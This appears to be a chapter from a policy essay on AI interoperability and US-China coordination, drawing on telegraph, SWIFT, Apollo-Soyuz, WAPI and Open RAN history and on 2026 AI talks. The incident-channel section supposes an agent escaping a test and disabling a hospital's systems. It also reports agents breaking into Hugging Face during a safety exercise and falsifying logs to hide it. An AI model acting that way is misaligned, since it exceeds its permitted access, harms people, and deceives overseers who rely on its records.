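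In August 1914, within hours of declaring war, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. German diplomats then had to send messages over routes other countries controlled. In 1917 British intelligence intercepted a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, proposed an alliance with Mexico, and the scandal helped bring the United States into the war. Faveri and colleagues conclude that the telegraph system depended on trust, and that shared infrastructure could become a weapon once trust was gone. They advise designers of AI frameworks to assume trust will break down and to rely on verification instead.

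Britain's advantage came from controlling the telegraph cables. Everyone used the same code, but knowing it didn't help Germany once Britain cut the lines.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their examples include SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks because of European sanctions. The banks could still write valid payment messages, but SWIFT no longer delivered them.

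MCP has no central server, which would make it harder to use against a rival. Two companies in Shanghai can connect an agent to a database without sending anything through the United States. The hubs in AI are the chip makers, the large cloud companies and the suppliers of the best models. For example, in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its Claude models. Those companies may still use MCP, which Anthropic invented, because its licence is open to everyone. A registry of trusted MCP servers could become another hub.

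### A shared docking system

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock two of their spacecraft in orbit. Existing docking systems had a probe on one craft and a matching cone on the other, so one craft had to be active and the other passive. Engineers from both countries designed a new system with the same kind of ring on each craft, so either could take the active role. This suited two rivals who each wanted to be an equal partner, and it meant that either country might one day rescue the other's crew.

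Linking Apollo and Soyuz took more than a docking ring. Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at normal pressure. The Americans built an airlock module to go between the two craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz for the flight. The crews also trained in each other's countries and learned each other's languages. The craft docked in July 1975.

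The project produced the kind of routine contact that Cihon hopes for from standards bodies. But the two governments had already decided to improve relations when they approved it, and the contact didn't stop relations from getting worse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, plans for more joint flights had little chance. No American craft docked with a Russian one again until 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. That craft used a descendant of the 1975 design, and the shared standard made cooperation easier to resume.

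### Standards as part of the rivalry

A dispute about wireless networks shows how the first game can go wrong. In 2003, China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to support WAPI, a Chinese security standard that competed with Wi-Fi's own. China's technical complaint was fair, since Wi-Fi's original encryption was weak. But WAPI's encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with selected Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors.

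Intel said it wouldn't comply with China's WAPI requirement, and senior American officials protested. China postponed the requirement in 2004. Two years later, ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in favour of an improved version of Wi-Fi's security. China later required many phones to support WAPI alongside Wi-Fi, which let both sides keep their standard at some extra cost to manufacturers.

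The payoffs explain part of this, because each side wanted its own standard to win. But in the game, both sides would rather share a standard than have none in common. That may not be true of security standards, since a government that suspects a rival of hiding a weakness in the encryption could prefer incompatible equipment. Publishing the encryption method lets outsiders look for such weaknesses, which is one reason to insist on open standards for agents' identity and permissions.

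Open RAN, a set of public interfaces for mobile network equipment, made interoperability a means of excluding a rival. The radios in a mobile network and the computers that process their signals usually come from one supplier, because the interfaces between them are partly proprietary. Huawei was the largest supplier, and the United States warned its allies that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on them or disrupt their networks. Operators that dropped Huawei had little choice besides Ericsson and Nokia. Open RAN lets operators buy the parts from different companies, and in 2022 the US Congress provided $1.5 billion to support such alternatives.

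The results so far are modest. AT&T's largest Open RAN contract, worth up to $14 billion, went to Ericsson in 2023, so at first it strengthened an established supplier. The rivalry also disrupted the standards work. China Mobile helped found the O-RAN Alliance, which writes many of the specifications, and several other Chinese companies joined. Some of those companies were on a US blacklist, and in 2021 Nokia paused its work there for fear of American penalties.

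Replacing Huawei with Open RAN probably makes blackmail harder, but it could make war more or less likely. A country that doesn't rely on a rival's equipment has less to fear from the rival and may be calmer in a crisis. But two countries that no longer depend on each other lose less by breaking off relations.

### Common protocols and separate AI industries

American and Chinese AI companies now share protocols, but most of the underlying technology is diverging. Alibaba's cloud service lets developers give MCP tools to agents that run on its own Qwen models. Huawei also supports MCP, and it connects its phone assistant to apps through A2A. But both companies design their own AI chips, and Huawei has its own software for programming them.

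American export rules encourage this separation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence, and Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to build their own supply. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chip makers are probably many years behind.

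The United States also wants other countries to buy American AI as a package. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, in which a group of companies offers chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. A government that buys the package gets working AI quickly and one group of suppliers to hold responsible, but it may find it harder to mix in Chinese, European or local products. Open protocols would let it replace an application, but they wouldn't help if Washington threatened to cut off its chip supply.

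In July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In late September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

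The two governments disagree about what the rules should be and who should write them. Their companies can share MCP because engineers settled on it without waiting for either government. But verification standards would need both governments' consent, because only governments can admit inspectors to military or other secret projects.

### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States have started to discuss AI directly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first round took place during trade talks in September. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

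The United States and China haven't yet agreed on what to call their AI talks. The White House chose "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The American side also described the talks planned for November as the first, but China counted them as the next round. These differences are harmless in a press release, but an alert about a "serious incident" would be dangerous if each side understood the term differently.

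The planned content is closer than a common protocol to what the race game requires. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. Earlier he had suggested discussing autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

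The incident channel would mostly reduce false alarms. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Wuhan. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If American officials call within an hour, explain what happened and provide the agent's records, the Chinese officials would have a reason to wait before responding.

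VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions one such accident, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If agents can falsify logs, a foreign government can't trust the logs unless a separate system has kept a copy.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do this. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA also interviewed, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that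 use AI, and says that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

The threshold for reporting is difficult to set. If it is too low, officials receive so many minor reports that they stop reading them closely, and if it is too high, the first message arrives after the damage has become a crisis. A government also has a reason to keep quiet, because every report reveals something to its rival about what its AI can do and where its defences are weak. Triolo said that whether the channel lasts through tense periods depends on how the two sides protect such information.

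The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Beijing was threatening countermeasures against the new chip limits at the time. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that the summit wouldn't change America's basic decision to compete with China.

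The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't launch a major military operation by itself. This may be the most important result. It covers much more than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is also much vaguer. VOA found that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved", but has no time to check any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders may come to rely on the machine's recommendations under the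 pressure of war.

Bessent said that competition has nothing to do with this agreement. That would be true if both countries were safer with a human in charge whatever the other did. But Liao said China's military wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. If a human slows a weapon down, each side gains by secretly removing the human, and the problem becomes the race game again. The two countries then need a way to check that humans are still in charge, but a foreign inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a person or a program gave an order.

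The two governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow. Talks that produce shared test methods and a working alert channel would still be useful, though neither country would learn from them whether the other was racing.

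### Companies that offer to slow down together

AI companies face a similar race among themselves. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

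In a race, the evaluators are the most useful part of the proposal because they increase *q*. An outside evaluator with access to a company's training plans could report that the company had started a much larger training run than it had promised. The companies would have to agree on what the evaluators may see, which events they must report, and to whom. Evaluators who follow different methods, or who need the company's permission to publish, would reassure competitors much less.

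Agreeing on a pace is harder than admitting evaluators. Each company has several rivals, and if three of them pause, a fourth that carries on benefits. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that Meta didn't think the whole industry needed to slow down. An agreement between competitors to delay their products may also break competition law, since to customers it resembles a cartel. A government could solve both problems by setting the same limit for everyone.

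The American government doesn't seem inclined to slow AI development. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right about the danger, a pause that covers only American companies would make each of them safer from the others but leave the country more exposed. Their agreement to pause would then last only as long as the companies and their government believed that Chinese developers were far behind or also slowing down.

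### One joint project instead of a race

Instead of running separate projects that check on one another, rivals could integrate fully and own one AI project together. If the United States and China had only one project between them, neither could race ahead of the other. They would share the chips, researchers and results, and the project's managers could stop to test a dangerous model without fear of falling behind.

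*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, considers merging Western companies' projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A merger would end the race between those companies, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. The merged project would have more computing power, so it might gain a longer lead and use part of it to be careful. But China might see a single project with government backing as a threat and speed up. Security could improve because there would be fewer places to protect, or get worse because the merged project would be a more tempting target for spies.

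The main objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. When several companies have similar models, customers can leave one that abuses its position, and the government can use one company's AI to examine another's. A single project removes these checks. If its AI were far ahead of everyone else's, the few people in charge could gain an advantage in business, politics or war that no outsider could match. For this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be a mistake.

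A project that rivals own jointly would spread the power at the top more widely. Forethought has suggested learning from Intelsat, an organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, so the United States, which led the organisation, had the most votes, but it needed some support from other members for important decisions. This arrangement worked for telephone calls and television, but it would be harder with an AI that can also design weapons, because a member that loses a vote may fear for its safety as well as its profits.

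The members could also cheat. Each might send good researchers to the joint project but keep a secret one at home, and use what it learned from the joint project to speed up its own. So they would still need to track chips and inspect data centres, just as they would if they ran separate projects and agreed to go slowly. Inspections good enough to catch a secret project may also be good enough to let the two countries keep separate projects, which would avoid putting so much power in one place.

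In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control nuclear weapons because neither trusted the other enough to accept its order of steps. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the plan's inspections. It tested its own bomb in 1949.
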